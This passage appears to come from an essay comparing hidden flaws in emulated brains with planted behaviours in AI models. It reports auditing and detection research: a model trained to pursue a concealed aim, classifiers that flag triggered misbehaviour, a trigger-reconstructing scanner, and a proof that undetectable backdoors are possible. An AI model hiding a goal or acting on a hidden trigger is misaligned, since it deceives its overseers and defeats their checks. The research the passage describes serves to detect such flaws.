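Finding a flaw inside the mind is much harder. AI safety researchers usually practise on models in which they have planted a hidden behaviour, so that they know the right answer. In an experiment Anthropic published in 2025, one group trained a language model to pursue a concealed aim, and four other teams tried to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. Searching the training data was one of the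 most useful methods, but an emulated brain has no such data to search, because nobody recorded the life that shaped it.

Other methods read the signals inside the model while it runs. In 2024 Anthropic researchers reported that a simple classifier using these signals could predict almost perfectly when a model with a planted trigger was about to misbehave. It would make a good alarm to run on every copy, but it reacts only once the trigger is present, so it doesn't reveal the trigger in advance. In 2026 Microsoft researchers described a scanner that reconstructs the trigger from fragments of the text that planted the behaviour, which such models tend to repeat. The scanner needs the model file and works best when the trigger always produces much the same output.

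These methods can find some planted behaviours, and they work best when the searchers already suspect that something is there. None can show that a model has no hidden flaws, and there is a theoretical obstacle to doing so in general. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can plant a trigger that no efficient test can detect by querying it. That result concerns a deliberate attacker, and there is no reason to expect an accidental flaw to be so well hidden. But a flaw that arises by accident, from training or biology, may lack the single clear cause that planted behaviours usually have and that researchers know how to recognise.

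Nearly all of this work looks for behaviour triggered by an input. The template may contain no sign of flaws that depend on age. For example, if learning gradually makes a mind rigid, the cause is the learning rule acting over many years on whatever the mind encounters, and a healthy young brain would contain the same rule.
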